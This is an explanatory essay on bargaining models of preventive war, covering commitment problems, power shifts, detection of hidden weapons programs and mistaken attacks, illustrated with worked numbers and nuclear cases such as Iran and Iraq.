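# Power Shifts and Preventive War: Bargaining Models of Attacks on Nuclear Programs and Their Use for AI

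## Why rational states should be able to avoid war

Bargaining models of war are small mathematical models in which two states divide something both want, and either can fight instead of settling. International relations theorists use them to ask why wars happen, and in particular why a state that expects a rival to grow much stronger might attack before that happens. The best-known cases involve nuclear programs. Israel struck an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian facility in 2007, and the United States and Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites in 2025. More recently, writers on AI policy have applied the same reasoning to governments that fear a rival's lead in AI.

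The models start from a puzzle that Fearon (1995) put in its usual form in *Rationalist Explanations for War*. Wars destroy lives and wealth, and both sides know this beforehand. Whatever division of land or influence a war ends in, the two states could have agreed to it without fighting and kept what the fighting destroyed. Showing that one side had something to gain from a war therefore does not explain it. An explanation has to identify what stopped the two states from finding a settlement that left both better off. Fearon grants that leaders misjudge, and that some start wars whose costs fall on soldiers and citizens rather than on themselves. The models deliberately leave this out and treat each state as a single person who weighs costs and chances correctly, to explain why two such states would ever fight.

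### War as a costly lottery

Two states, D ("declining") and R ("rising"), divide a benefit of size 1. The names matter only once power begins to shift. D's share is x and R's is 1 − x. If the benefit is territory, these are the fractions of the land that each controls. Either state can go to war instead. D then wins everything with probability p and otherwise gets nothing, and fighting reduces D's payoff by cD and R's by cR, whoever wins. Fearon calls this a costly lottery. Its expected payoff is p − cD for D and 1 − p − cR for R.

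The costs of war are relative to the stakes, so a cost of 0.05 means that fighting is as bad for D as losing a twentieth of the whole benefit. Two states with little to win from each other therefore have high costs in this sense, even if neither army would suffer much.

*A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (Bas and Coe 2016) models a state, D, that watches the nuclear program of a rival, R. In one case in the online appendix, D would win a war with probability p = 0.9, and the losses from fighting are cD = 0.05 for D and cR = 0.01 for R. War is worth 0.9 − 0.05 = 0.85 to D, so D rejects any share of the disputed good below 0.85 and accepts any share above it. War is worth 0.1 − 0.01 = 0.09 to R, so R accepts any share above 0.09, which leaves up to 0.91 for D. Both states therefore prefer any division that gives D between 0.85 and 0.91 to war.

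Theorists call this stretch the bargaining range. In general it runs from p − cD to p + cR, so its width is the total that war would waste, cD + cR, here 0.06. Military strength moves the range up or down, which affects how much each side gets, but does not eliminate it. Fearon makes the same point with money. Two people can split $100 in any way they agree on, or each can pay $20 for an even chance at the whole sum. The gamble is worth $30 to each, so any split that gives each person more than $30 is better for both.

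This holds even when peace requires a very large concession. Suppose that D starts with only half the benefit. D would rather fight, for an expected 0.85, than stay at 0.5, so R can keep the peace only by handing over another 0.35. R should still concede, because that leaves it with 0.15, while war would leave it with an expected 0.09. Powell, in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), shows that whenever both states know all the facts, the one facing a demand does better to satisfy its rival than to fight, however large the concession. If it makes the offer, it can give the rival just enough and keep everything the war would have destroyed. In Bas and Coe's model D makes the offers and gets that surplus instead. It would ask for 0.91, leaving R barely willing to accept.

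The argument rests on three assumptions, none of which Fearon considers very strong. First, there must be a true probability of victory, even if the two states estimate it differently. Second, leaders must not like gambling for its own sake. A leader who preferred an even chance of everything or nothing to a certain half might reject every peaceful offer, but Fearon compares such a leader to a compulsive gambler and suggests only Hitler as a possible example. Third, the states must be able to divide the benefit finely. Some prizes are hard to divide, such as the Spanish throne, and the Franco-Prussian War of 1870 grew out of a dispute over which prince would take it. Fearon answers that states can usually pay each other, as the United States did when it bought Louisiana from France, or trade one issue against another.

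Powell's neater answer is that the two states could draw lots. If D gets the whole prize with probability 0.9 and R gets it otherwise, D expects 0.9 instead of the 0.85 it expects from war, and R expects 0.1 instead of 0.09. A risk-seeking state would also accept, since it gets the same gamble without the costs of war. So a deal exists even here, but the loser of the draw could fight instead of handing over the prize, and there may be no way to hold it to the deal.

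### Why bargaining can still fail

Fearon ends with two explanations that he finds convincing, one of which is private information. States know things about their own forces, plans and resolve that their rivals do not, and they gain by bluffing. Suppose R has quietly improved its defenses and knows that D's true chance of winning is only 0.8. R now expects 0.19 from war and will let D have no more than 0.81. D still believes its chance is 0.9 and insists on at least 0.85. Any share for D between 0.75 and 0.81 would in fact leave both better off than war, but D does not know enough to accept one. R could tell D about the defenses, but D has little reason to believe it, because R would want D to believe this even if it were false.

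Fearon's example is the war between Russia and Japan in 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain that they would win. The Japanese chief of staff gave Japan even odds if it attacked at once, and Japan had much better intelligence about the forces in the region. Russia kept refusing to compromise because its leaders did not think Japan would dare to fight. Japan had no good way to correct them, because they would not have believed an announcement and revealing the war plan would have ruined it.

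Powell accepts that this mechanism matters but thinks it fits some wars badly. If ignorance causes a war, the danger should fall as the two sides learn about each other. But before Britain went to war in 1939, the more its leaders learned of Hitler's aims, the surer they became that no concession they could live with would satisfy him. Days before the war, the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote to the prime minister that he saw no way of accommodating Hitler if Hitler really wanted to annex land in the east.

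Fearon's other explanation is the commitment problem. Two states may know everything about each other, including a deal that suits them both, and the deal can still fail because one of them will later have reason to break it. Inside a country, courts and police deal with much of this problem. Powell gives the example of two parties in a contract dispute, who will choose binding arbitration over an expensive lawsuit as long as the loser has to comply. No court can force a powerful state to comply. The United Nations has no standing army, and any of the five permanent members of its Security Council can veto the use of force. Theorists call this lack of a common authority anarchy, a term that here does not mean general disorder.

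The political scientist Kenneth Waltz wrote in 1959 that "war occurs because there is nothing to prevent it". Fearon replies that this explanation is incomplete, since it does not explain why states would choose a costly fight over a deal. In the running example, suppose that D and R settle on 0.88 for D and 0.12 for R. D would expect only 0.85 from attacking, and R would expect only 0.09. Neither has any reason to break the agreement, so it needs no enforcer. Anarchy, the lack of an enforcer, does harm only when something gives one side a reason to break an agreement.

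### Preemptive attack and preventive war

An advantage from striking first can be that reason. Fearon pictures two gunslingers in a town without a sheriff. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, and each would rather live in peace than fight a duel, but neither can trust the other to leave him alone. If D in the example wins with probability 0.93 when it attacks first and 0.87 when R does, D will hold its fire only for a share of at least 0.88, and R will hold its fire only if D's share is at most 0.88, so the range shrinks to a single point. If the gap between the two probabilities is greater than cD + cR, there is no peaceful division that both states would respect.

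A state makes a preemptive attack when it thinks its rival is about to attack and wants the advantage of striking first. Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages often cause wars by themselves. In July 1914 Europe's leaders had extreme ideas about the value of attacking first, but they had lived in peace with the same weapons until then. He thinks such advantages more likely narrow the bargaining range, which makes other causes of war more dangerous.

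Preventive war has a different motive, which Levy, in *Preventive War*, sums up as "better now than later". The attacker expects its rival to grow stronger, whether or not it expects an attack, and would rather fight while its odds are good than face the rival's demands, or a worse war, later. Levy adds that a state waging preventive war wants war in the short term, whereas a state that preempts does not want war but sees no choice. In the notation of the example, prevention depends on a fall in D's chance of winning from p to some lower value p', whereas preemption depends on who moves first. That fall is the power shift, and if it is large enough compared with the costs of war, it can make attack the better choice for D.

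Real wars seldom fit a single explanation. Levy cannot think of a war for which the preventive motive was sufficient, and prefers to use the term "preventive war" for a strategy rather than a type of war. Fearon uses the Russo-Japanese War, which began in 1904, to illustrate private information. Levy lists it among wars with a preventive motive, because Japan feared what Russia could do in East Asia once it had finished the Trans-Siberian Railway.

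Preventive attacks also range in scale from an air raid on one building to an invasion. Levy distinguishes limited preventive strikes from preventive wars, and warns that a strike can become a war if the target fights back. The basic models don't include this distinction. Bas and Coe (2012), in *Arms Diffusion and War*, leave out limited attacks for simplicity, reasoning that states would launch them for the same reasons they go to war.

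When the feared shift in power would come from a new weapon, preventive war overlaps with counterproliferation, which is action to stop or slow a particular state's weapons program. Bombing a reactor is both, while sabotaging its equipment is only counterproliferation, because Levy reserves "preventive war" for open military force and lists covert action among the alternatives. Nonproliferation is the wider effort to limit the spread of weapons, largely through rules that states accept, such as the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty and the inspections that go with it.

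### Breakout time and the value of the future

Whether to act against a program depends partly on how soon it could produce a weapon. Governments often judge this by breakout time, which is how long a state would need to make enough material for one weapon after deciding to do so. That amount is commonly taken to be 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran’s Nuclear Program* (2020), Iran's breakout time was two to three months before an interim agreement in 2013, about twelve months under the fuller 2015 deal, and three to six months by June 2020, after Iran had begun to breach that deal's limits.

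Building a usable bomb takes longer than making the material for it. According to an Israeli assessment from June 2020, Iran would need six months to make the material and about two years to build the weapon. In May 2026 Reuters reported, in *War fails to cripple Iran's nuclear capability*, that US intelligence estimated Iran would need up to a year to build a weapon, the same as the summer before, despite two months of war. Breakout time also measures capacity, not intent. Iran's breakout time fell by half or more between 2019 and 2020, while the US State Department judged that Iran had not decided to build a bomb.

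A power shift lies in the future, so the models have to compare later benefits with present ones. They use a discount factor, δ, a number between 0 and 1 that gives the value today of a benefit of 1 next period. A more patient state has a higher δ. With δ = 0.9, a benefit of 1 is worth 0.9 if it comes next period and 0.81 if it comes the period after. A benefit of 1 in every period, starting now, is worth 1/(1 − δ) = 10 in total, and the present period makes up a tenth of that. With δ = 0.5, the total is only 2, and the present period makes up half.

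In Bas and Coe's models, the winner of a war takes the benefit in that period and every later one, and both states bear the costs of war in every period too. Over the long run, war is therefore worth 0.85 × 10 = 8.5 to D and 0.09 × 10 = 0.9 to R. Together they get 9.4 out of a possible 10, because war destroys the other 0.6. A lasting division at 0.88 would give D 8.8 and R 1.2, so both would prefer it to war. Each of these values is ten times its one-period equivalent, so the longer game gives neither state a new reason to fight.

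Fearon counts the costs of war only once in his own many-period model. At δ = 0.9, a cost of 0.05 in every period equals a one-time cost of 0.5, so the cost figures in the two models are not directly comparable.

The table lists all the notation, with the values from Bas and Coe's appendix. The arithmetic so far has used every symbol except p'.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
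| D | the declining state, which expects to become relatively weaker | |
| R | the rising state, which D expects to become stronger | |
| x | D's share of the benefit in one period; R gets 1 − x | |
| p | D's chance of winning a war now | 0.9 |
| p' | D's chance of winning a war after the power shift | 0.55 |
| cD | D's cost of war, per period | 0.05 |
| cR | R's cost of war, per period | 0.01 |
| δ | discount factor | 0.9 |

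## How an expected loss of power can make war the better choice

Suppose both states know that D's chance of winning a war will fall from 0.9 today to 0.55 next period and stay there, perhaps because R is about to finish a nuclear weapon. Nothing else changes, so war still wastes 0.06 of the benefit in every period, and the two states agree on every number. Fearon showed that D may still do better by attacking today, even though both states would prefer a lasting deal.

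### What R can offer and what it cannot promise

An attack would leave R with an expected 0.09 per period, so R has good reason to buy D off. The most it can offer today is the whole benefit, worth 1, for one period. Offers about the future are worth less, because R will honor them only if it still wants to when the time comes. From the next period on, R would win a war with probability 0.45, so fighting would be worth 0.45 − 0.01 = 0.44 to it in each period. Whatever R promises now, it will then refuse to accept less than 0.44, so D can count on a share of at most 0.56, or p' + cR.

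With δ = 0.9, a share of 0.56 in every period from the next one on is worth 0.9 × 0.56 × 10 = 5.04 today. Adding the 1 that D gets at once makes 6.04. War now is worth 8.5, so D attacks. In general, D attacks if

(p − cD)/(1 − δ) > 1 + δ(p' + cR)/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ and rearranging gives a simpler form:

**δ(1 − p' − cR) > 1 − p + cD**

The left side is the share that R can secure by force once it is strong, discounted because it starts one period later. The right side is how far D's war payoff falls short of having the whole benefit forever. In the example, the left side is 0.9 × 0.44 = 0.396 and the right side is 0.1 + 0.05 = 0.15, so the condition holds.

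| Outcome | Total value to D | Total value to R |
|---|---|---|
| War now | 8.5 | 0.9 |
| Peace, with the most that R can credibly offer | 6.04 | 3.96 |
| A lasting division that gives D 0.88 | 8.8 | 1.2 |

Both states prefer the third outcome to the first, but they can't reach it because R would demand new terms one period later, when it would be getting 0.12 and could get 0.44 by fighting. Just to make D indifferent between peace and war, R would have to give up everything today and then leave D about 0.83 in every later period. R can't make up the difference with a single payment either, because it would have to hand over 3.46 today and the whole benefit is worth only 1 per period.

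How large does the shift have to be? Writing it as Δ = p − p', the condition becomes

δΔ > (1 − δ)(1 − p) + cD + δcR.

The smallest shift that triggers war is 0.21 at δ = 0.5 and about 0.08 at δ = 0.9, and it falls to cD + cR = 0.06, the width of the bargaining range, as δ approaches 1. With the example's shift of 0.35, D would attack at any δ above about 0.34. Patience makes war more likely here, although it usually helps cooperation, because a patient D cares little about having everything for one period and a great deal about all the periods after it.

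These figures assume that D will get the best terms a strong R would ever accept. In Fearon's own model, the rising state makes the demands and pushes D down to the point where D barely prefers peace to war, which is 0.50 in the example instead of 0.56. In the notation used here, his condition for war is δ(1 − p') − (1 − p) > cD(1 − δ)², with D's cost of war counted once. At δ = 0.9 and the equivalent one-time cost of 0.5, a shift of less than 0.02 is enough to cause war. As δ approaches 1, any shift is enough. The condition in bold is therefore the cautious one, since when it holds there will be war whichever state makes the offers.

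### The peace that D would have to accept

In this model R never attacks D. If D lets the shift happen, the two states settle peacefully, with D getting a share between 0.50 and 0.56. D goes to war because it expects 0.85 from fighting. Fearon stresses this because in the usual account of preventive war the declining state fears a later attack, whereas in his argument it "fears the peace it will have to accept". D can therefore have a reason to attack a nuclear program even if it is certain that R would never use the bomb.

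Fearon's example is the 1991 war over Kuwait. If Iraq had gone on to conquer Saudi Arabia, it would have controlled enough oil to press oil-dependent countries for concessions, though it would not have invaded the United States. He reads the war as an effort to keep Iraq from gaining that leverage.

D has a commitment problem of its own. If it could commit to fighting in the next period rather than giving in to R's new demands, R would gain nothing from its new strength, and D would have no reason to attack now. But R knows that war will be worth only 0.50 to D by then, and that D will therefore accept any offer above that.

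Neither problem depends on bad intentions or ignorance. Fearon assumes that each state fully understands the other's motives and knows that the other wants to avoid the costs of war. R would break the deal because of the position it will be in, so a new leader with milder aims would not remove the danger. D attacks partly because both sides agree about how their power is about to change, contrary to the historian Geoffrey Blainey's argument that states that agree on their relative power are very unlikely to fight.

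Before the First World War, German leaders feared the growth of Russia's army. Even without attacking, a stronger Russia could have pursued a bolder policy in the Balkans, which the leaders of Austria-Hungary and Germany thought would endanger the stability of the Austro-Hungarian Empire. Russia might have liked to promise restraint to avoid a preventive attack, but Fearon thinks such a promise would have been too obviously unenforceable to be worth proposing, because Austria would have had to put up with a somewhat more aggressive policy once Russia was stronger. He does not claim that this logic caused the war. German leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down over Serbia, and he thinks the fear of decline made them much more willing to risk that it would not.

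### Powell's general condition

Powell (2004), in *The Inefficient Use of Power*, showed that the same problem arises well beyond war. His condition uses the amount that each side can lock in by using force, whatever the other does. Call these amounts MD and MR, and let B be the total of all present and future benefits. Bargaining must break down if

δMR(next period) − MR(now) > B − [MR(now) + MD(now)].

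The inequality means that there will be conflict if one side's power, measured by what it can lock in, grows in a single period by more than the two sides would save by not fighting. In the running example, R can lock in 0.9 now and 4.4 next period, so the left side is 0.9 × 4.4 − 0.9 = 3.06. The right side is 10 − 9.4 = 0.6. The inequality also means that the amounts the two sides can take by fighting add up to more than there is to divide. D can take 8.5 by fighting now and R can take the equivalent of 3.96 by fighting next period, which makes 12.46 out of 10.

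An expected loss of power can also lead to conflict within a country. In a model of political transitions by Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, a poor majority governs and a rich elite can stage a coup, but the elite's losses from a coup are low enough to make it worthwhile only in an economic slump. The poor would promise years of low taxes to prevent a coup, but once the economy recovers, the threat disappears and they no longer have a reason to keep taxes low. The rich expect this, so they stage the coup during the slump. Rui de Figueiredo applied the idea to political parties, arguing that a party that rarely wins office will lock in its policies when it does, even if doing so has drawbacks. He found that American fiscal conservatives were more likely to propose a line-item veto, which lets a governor strike out single items of spending, in states where they were politically weak.

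Powell considers the direct evidence for the mechanism strongest in settings like this one, where an election can move power from one party to the other overnight. He finds it less clear how military power could change so fast. Shifts from one country's economy growing faster than another's look too small to cause war in this way, though he adds that it is very hard to choose realistic numbers for such simple models. His doubt applies much less to a weapon that arrives all at once, and several small shifts in a row can also add up.

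If power never shifts, the condition never holds. The left side is then slightly negative, because R values the same payoff less when it comes a period later, while the right side can't be negative. Powell uses this to explain why conflict isn't inevitable in the familiar infinitely repeated games, where players can sustain cooperation if they are patient enough.

In his 2006 article Powell describes the costs of war differently, as a fraction d of the benefit that fighting destroys. D's war payoff per period is then p(1 − d) and R's is (1 − p)(1 − d). If both states are patient, there will be war when

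Δ(1 − d) > d.

With d = 0.06, the shift must exceed 0.06/0.94, or about 0.064. This is slightly more than the earlier threshold of 0.06, because a state's costs now grow with its chance of winning, and R's chance is growing.

Powell then argues that preemptive attack works through the same mechanism. If D talks instead of attacking, R can strike first, which in the earlier first-strike example lowers D's chance of winning from 0.93 to 0.87. This is also a power shift, even though neither army has changed. If striking first raises a state's chance by f and being attacked lowers it by f (here 0.03), patient states will fight when 2f(1 − d) > d. This is the preventive-war condition with 2f in place of Δ.

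States also bargain over things that are themselves sources of power, such as the Golan Heights, which Israel captured in 1967. A concession makes the rival stronger, and the rival can then ask for more. Fearon found in a 1996 paper that this need not lead to war. If each small piece of land changes the odds of winning a war only slightly, the rising state can ask at every step for just as much as the other state will give up without fighting. War becomes possible when a single concession would change the odds sharply, as the transfer of a mountain pass might.

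The size of the jump needed depends on which state makes the offers. Powell shows that any jump is enough if both states are patient and the one that wants more land makes the offers. If the other state makes them, the jump must be at least d/(1 − d), which is again about 0.064, because that state keeps what is saved by avoiding war and will give this up only to avoid a larger loss.

Fearon suggests that this kind of problem contributed to the war between Finland and the Soviet Union in 1939. Stalin wanted some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, apparently to defend Leningrad. The Finns refused, and one of their main reasons was that they expected him to use the islands to press them for more.

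Powell treats the cost of deterrence as a separate cause of war, because it involves no shift in power. Deterring an enemy costs money every year, and a state may decide that one attempt to remove the threat would cost less than guarding against it forever. In a 1953 letter to his secretary of state, President Eisenhower thought the United States could deter a nuclear-armed Soviet Union, but he feared that the permanent cost might drive the country to war or to some form of dictatorship, and he wondered whether it had a duty to choose when to go to war. If neither side gains by attacking first and both are patient, at least one of them will prefer war when fighting would destroy less than the two together spend on arms. An expected loss of power, the cost of deterrence, or both could motivate a preventive attack.

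### Why not bargain over power itself?

R could avoid war by giving up some of its future strength. Fearon noted that a rising state can have a reason to do this, citing the old European practice of compensation, in which a state that gained territory allowed its rivals to gain some too. *Bargaining over power* (Chadefaux 2011) turns this idea into a formal objection. In its model, two states divide a territory over two periods, and each holds a share of the military resources that decide who would win a war. A large enough shift in power still leads to war if the states can bargain only over the territory, but they never fight if they can also bargain over the resources, however large the shift would have been.

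In the running example, R has to keep D's chance of winning from falling below about 0.82, which it could do by giving up more than three quarters of its expected rise. If R also lets D have the whole benefit today, it can keep about 0.17 per period from the next period on. That makes 1.5 in total, against 0.9 from war, so R does better by staying weaker.

This is more than another promise because it changes the situation in which R will later choose. A state that has scrapped a battleship needs years to build another. But the argument assumes that R cannot quickly rebuild what it has given up, and that D can tell if R starts rebuilding.

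Chadefaux argues that states have often struck such bargains:

- After the First World War Britain had the largest navy, but the United States had a bigger economy and had announced that it would build a fleet "second to none". In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 these two countries, Japan, France and Italy limited their fleets, which meant destroying 15 existing ships and 11 unfinished ones.
- In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 the two sides negotiated over the Soviet missiles themselves, before the missiles could change the balance.
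- France and West Germany put their coal and steel under a common authority in 1951, so that Germany's economy could grow without becoming a military threat to France.
- Russia's victories over Turkey alarmed Austria in 1769, and the partition of Poland in 1772 restored the balance by giving Austria land too. The Poles paid for that settlement.

These cases show that states do bargain over power. They are weaker evidence that the bargains prevented wars, since Britain and the United States might well have stayed at peace without a naval treaty. Chadefaux replies that such bargains are probably more common than they look, because many states quietly hold back when they expect a rival to react. That is plausible but hard to test.

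He then sets out the conditions under which his own solution fails, and several of them matter for nuclear programs. A state can't give up half of its first nuclear weapon, so R may have to choose between a concession too small to satisfy D and one so large that R has to fear D. In the running example, this alone would not cause a war. If R gave up the bomb altogether, D's chance would stay at 0.9 and R could expect at least 0.09 per period, which is no worse than being attacked. D could also offer R something more and still do better than by attacking. The difficulty is making sure that R has stopped and will not start again, especially since R chooses whether to arm.

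Some sources of power are too valuable to give up. Economic growth pays for weapons and everything else, and Chadefaux doubts that China would slow its growth to reassure its neighbors. In a version of his model where the same territory provides both income and strength, war is possible if the rising state cares less about the future than the declining state. The declining state then wants a large concession now to make up for its later weakness, and the impatient rising state won't make it. Chadefaux suggests that a declining autocracy facing a rising democracy might be the most dangerous pair, since autocrats may be able to plan further ahead, but he admits that nobody can observe states' discount rates well enough to check.

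Third countries are another obstacle. If R weakens itself to reassure D, it also becomes weaker against every other rival, and it may prefer a war with D to years of giving way to the rest. Chadefaux's three-state model of this is simple and leaves out alliances, so it shows only that such a war is possible. Domestic politics can also be an obstacle. In 1930 an assassin tried to kill the Japanese prime minister, Hamaguchi, who had signed a further naval agreement that many on the right and in the army regarded as treason. A later government may also drop the schedule of reductions that an earlier one accepted.

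### How could fighting solve the problem?

In *The Armed Peace*, Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) raised a different difficulty. If a commitment problem causes a war, the war should end only when that problem is gone. In the models so far, war removes the problem by letting one side win everything. But by their count, 67 of the 104 wars between states from 1816 to 1991 ended before either side had won a total military victory. If two states can make peace while the problem still exists, it is hard to see how the problem caused the war. The political scientist Erik Gartzke had concluded that any explanation of war between rational states must involve private information after all.

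They reply that fighting destroys the wealth that made an attack tempting, which makes the power shift smaller. They model war as a series of battles between two sides that can stop and negotiate at any point. The shift comes from the possibility of surprise attack: if one side lays down its arms and the other attacks, the side that stopped bears the whole risk of collapse, and a side that survives its rival's collapse takes everything that is left.

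In their numerical example, each side starts with 30 units of resources, and they dispute a prize worth 12, so 72 units are at stake. Every battle costs each side 1 unit and carries an 18 percent chance that one of them collapses. For the first five periods, the potential gain is so large that even a threat to fight to exhaustion would not deter a surprise attack. From the sixth period on, such a threat would deter an attack if the other side believed it, but the other side does not, because both know that they would rather settle than fight to the end.

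They settle in period 13, after twelve battles, with 48 units remaining. An attack at that point would mean seven more battles before the next chance of peace, and this credible threat is enough to deter both sides. If they divide the remaining units equally, each gets 24. Each would have done better to give up the prize at the start and keep its 30 units.

The example shows that a commitment problem can cause a war that ends in a settlement, even when both sides know everything, but not that such endings are common. Each battle has an 18 percent chance of destroying one side, so both survive twelve battles only about one time in eleven. Leventoğlu and Slantchev chose the numbers to illustrate the logic, not to match real wars.

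Their power shift also comes from surprise attack rather than a growing weapons program, though they expect the lesson to carry over because Powell traced both to one mechanism. A war over a weapons program might end more simply, because if D destroys the program, the expected shift disappears and both states can stop fighting, at least until R rebuilds. But the US estimate for Iran was unchanged after two months of war in 2026, which suggests that fighting does not always set a program back.

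## When the rise is a choice that can be hidden

So far R's power has grown by itself, as an economy might. But a government has to decide to start a nuclear program and pay for it, usually years before it yields a weapon. *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro 2013) models that decision when D can see it only imperfectly. In the model, a power shift that D can see from the start never leads to war, however large it is. War happens only when R can hide its decision, and D sometimes attacks a state that has no program.

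In *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, the political scientist Matthew Kocher argues that power shifts fast enough to be dangerous almost always come from decisions to build military power. In the 1980s the Japanese and German economies grew quickly relative to the American economy, but neither country built a powerful military, and the United States never saw them as security threats. Iran's economy was not gaining on America's, but a decision to build a bomb would have transformed the relationship by making Iran safe from an American invasion for the first time.

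### The two-period game

The game runs as follows:

1. R decides whether to pay m for a weapons program, which will make it stronger only in the next period.
2. D looks for evidence. If R has a program, D finds proof of it with probability s. If R has none, D finds nothing.
3. D attacks or offers a division of the benefit, and R accepts the offer or fights.
4. In the second period the two states divide the benefit again. If R armed and D held its fire, D's chance of winning a war has fallen from p to p'. If D attacked, the program is gone and the chance is still p.

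D never finds evidence of a program that does not exist, but finding nothing does not prove that R has none. War also does less than in the earlier models. It lasts one period, wastes cD + cR once, and leaves R with its old strength, so fighting only preserves the existing balance.

Suppose that the program costs 0.1 and the other numbers are those of the running example. D makes the offers, so R gets what it could get by fighting, which is 0.09 per period while it is weak and 0.44 once it has the weapon. The totals over both periods are:

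| | D holds its fire | D attacks |
|---|---|---|
| R does not arm | D 1.73, R 0.17 | D 1.67, R 0.17 |
| R arms | D 1.41, R 0.39 | D 1.67, R 0.07 |

Arming is worth its cost, m, to R only if δΔ > m, where Δ is the shift p − p'. Here δΔ is 0.9 × 0.35 = 0.315, so R would be tempted by a program costing 0.1, but would not want one costing more than 0.315 even if D never noticed it. D will attack a program it knows about only if δΔ exceeds the combined cost of war, cD + cR, which is 0.06 here. If that combined cost were more than 0.315, R would pay to arm and D would accept worse terms rather than fight.

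### Why an open program never starts

Now suppose D sees everything, so s = 1. If R arms, D attacks, because D gets 1.67 from attacking and 1.41 from not attacking. R then gets 0.07 instead of the 0.17 it would get without a program. R therefore does not arm, D sees this, and neither state fights.

R is deterred here by the prospect of losing the money it spends on a program that D then destroys. The war itself doesn't deter R, because an attack leaves it with the same 0.09 that D would have offered. A larger shift in power doesn't weaken the deterrent, since it gives D more reason to carry out its threat to attack.

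In the last section, D attacked because R could not promise to be moderate once it was strong. In this game, R can avoid becoming strong, and D can check that it has. The result depends on a delay between R's decision to build a weapon and the weapon's completion, because without one D would have no time to attack. It also requires that D can destroy the program with losses it is willing to accept.

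Kocher finds this somewhat reassuring in China's case. China has had nuclear weapons since 1964, and he thinks the main remaining way for it to shift the balance quickly is to build a navy that can operate worldwide. That would take decades and be easy to see, so he expects the United States could deter it.

He also concludes that the classic commitment problem cannot explain preventive war. Debs and Monteiro are more careful. In a reply to a critic, they agree that a state's inability to promise not to arm can cause war, but only if its rival might fail to notice the arming in time.

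D's view of R doesn't have to be perfect. R profits from a secret program only if it escapes detection, so even if D never attacks without proof, R will not arm as long as

**(1 − s)δΔ ≤ m.**

In the example D has to be able to catch a program at least 68 percent of the time.

### What secrecy does to both states

If D catches a program only half the time, R's expected gain from a secret program is 0.5 × 0.315 = 0.16, more than the 0.1 it costs, so D's threat to attack if it finds proof no longer deters R. When D finds nothing, it would still attack if it were sure that R was arming. But if R were sure of an attack, it would not arm, and then D would have no reason to attack, which would make arming attractive again.

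The only stable outcome is one in which neither state can predict what the other will do. R arms with a probability of 32 percent, and D attacks with a probability of 37 percent when it finds nothing. The 32 percent can represent D's uncertainty about what kind of government it faces, and the 37 percent can represent R's uncertainty about D, so no leader has to choose at random.

The probabilities make D indifferent between attacking and waiting, and R indifferent between starting a program and not. If D finds nothing, there is still a 19 percent chance that R has a program, so waiting reduces D's expected payoff by 0.19 × 0.315 = 0.06, the same amount a war would destroy. R gains from a program only if D misses it and then does not attack. This happens 32 percent of the time, so R's expected gain is 0.32 × 0.315 = 0.1, which equals the program's cost.

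In the example, R has no program with a probability of 68 percent, and D still attacks in 37 percent of those cases. This is a mistaken preventive war, an attack on a state whose program was absent or less advanced than the attacker feared. The overall chance of war is 47 percent, and slightly more than half of the wars are mistaken. Debs and Monteiro avoid the word "accidental" because D means to start the war and is wrong only about R's program. D also makes no error of reasoning, since it attacks knowing that R may well have no program.

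Better intelligence makes war less likely, and fewer of the wars that do happen are mistaken:

| Chance that D detects a program | R arms | D attacks after finding nothing | Chance of war | Share of wars that are mistaken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 23% | 60% | 62% | 75% |
| 50% | 32% | 37% | 47% | 53% |
| 60% | 37% | 21% | 38% | 34% |
| 70% | 0 | 0 | 0 | none |

As detection improves, R arms more often, until detection passes a threshold and R stops arming altogether. R arms more often because a search that finds nothing reassures D more when detection is better, so R can take the risk more often before D grows suspicious enough to attack. The chance of war is still about 29 percent just below the threshold, a detection rate of 68 percent, and zero just above it. An improvement in monitoring that falls just short of the threshold may therefore look disappointing, even though a slightly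 larger one would have eliminated the risk of war.

R gains nothing from being able to hide a program. Its expected total is 0.17, the same as if D could see everything, because the gains from the occasional secret program that succeeds only offset the losses from the rest. D loses 0.06, with 0.03 due to wars and 0.03 due to R's spending on arming. The two could stay at peace if R could show that it has no program, but D would miss evidence of a program half the time, so finding none doesn't show that there isn't one.

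### Why effective attacks are more often mistaken

In a longer version of the game, the two states interact indefinitely, and an attack stops R from restarting its program for N periods. Debs and Monteiro call N the effectiveness of a preventive war. Suppose an attack costs D 0.5 and R 0.1, once, so that the long-run costs of war match those in the running example. Suppose also that the program costs 1 in total and that D detects it half the time.

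If N is 1, D never attacks, because war would delay R too briefly to be worthwhile, and R arms. At N = 2 an attack becomes worthwhile. R then arms in 32 percent of the periods in which it is free to, and 53 percent of the wars are mistaken. At N = 10 R arms in only 7 percent of those periods, but 87 percent of the wars are mistaken. The chance of war in any such period falls only from 47 percent at N = 2 to 39 percent at N = 10.

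When an attack buys more time, D is willing to launch one on weaker suspicion, so R has to arm less often to keep D indifferent between attacking and holding off. But D still attacks 37 percent of the time after finding nothing, because that rate depends on how much R stands to gain from a secret program, which a more effective attack doesn't change. D therefore attacks almost as often as before and finds a program much less often. Lower losses from war have the same effect. So the conditions that make a preventive war look like a good option, low losses and a lasting result, also make it more likely that R had no program.

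These figures assume that neither state's choices depend on the other's past behavior. Debs and Monteiro also consider an arrangement in which D gives R a little extra in every period when D finds no program. In the example, R would need about 0.06 per period to stay unarmed, and D would give up to 0.08 at N = 10, so the two states could avoid war altogether. But the more effective an attack would be, the less D will give, because an attack disarms R without any concession. If an attack ended the program for good, D would give at most 0.054 and the arrangement would fail. Debs and Monteiro show that it can fail even when both states are very patient.

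### Uncertainty that keeps the peace

So uncertainty about whether R is arming leads to war, but uncertainty about how far the balance will shift can make war less likely. The models in the last section assume that both states know how much D's chance of winning will fall. *Peaceful Uncertainty* (Bas and Schub 2017) drops that assumption. In its model, each state estimates future shifts from its own and its rival's past and present capabilities, and keeps updating the estimate. Commitment problems still cause wars, but fewer than the earlier models predict. A state whose position suddenly improves is under less pressure to use the advantage while it lasts, because it doesn't know how quickly or completely the advantage will disappear.

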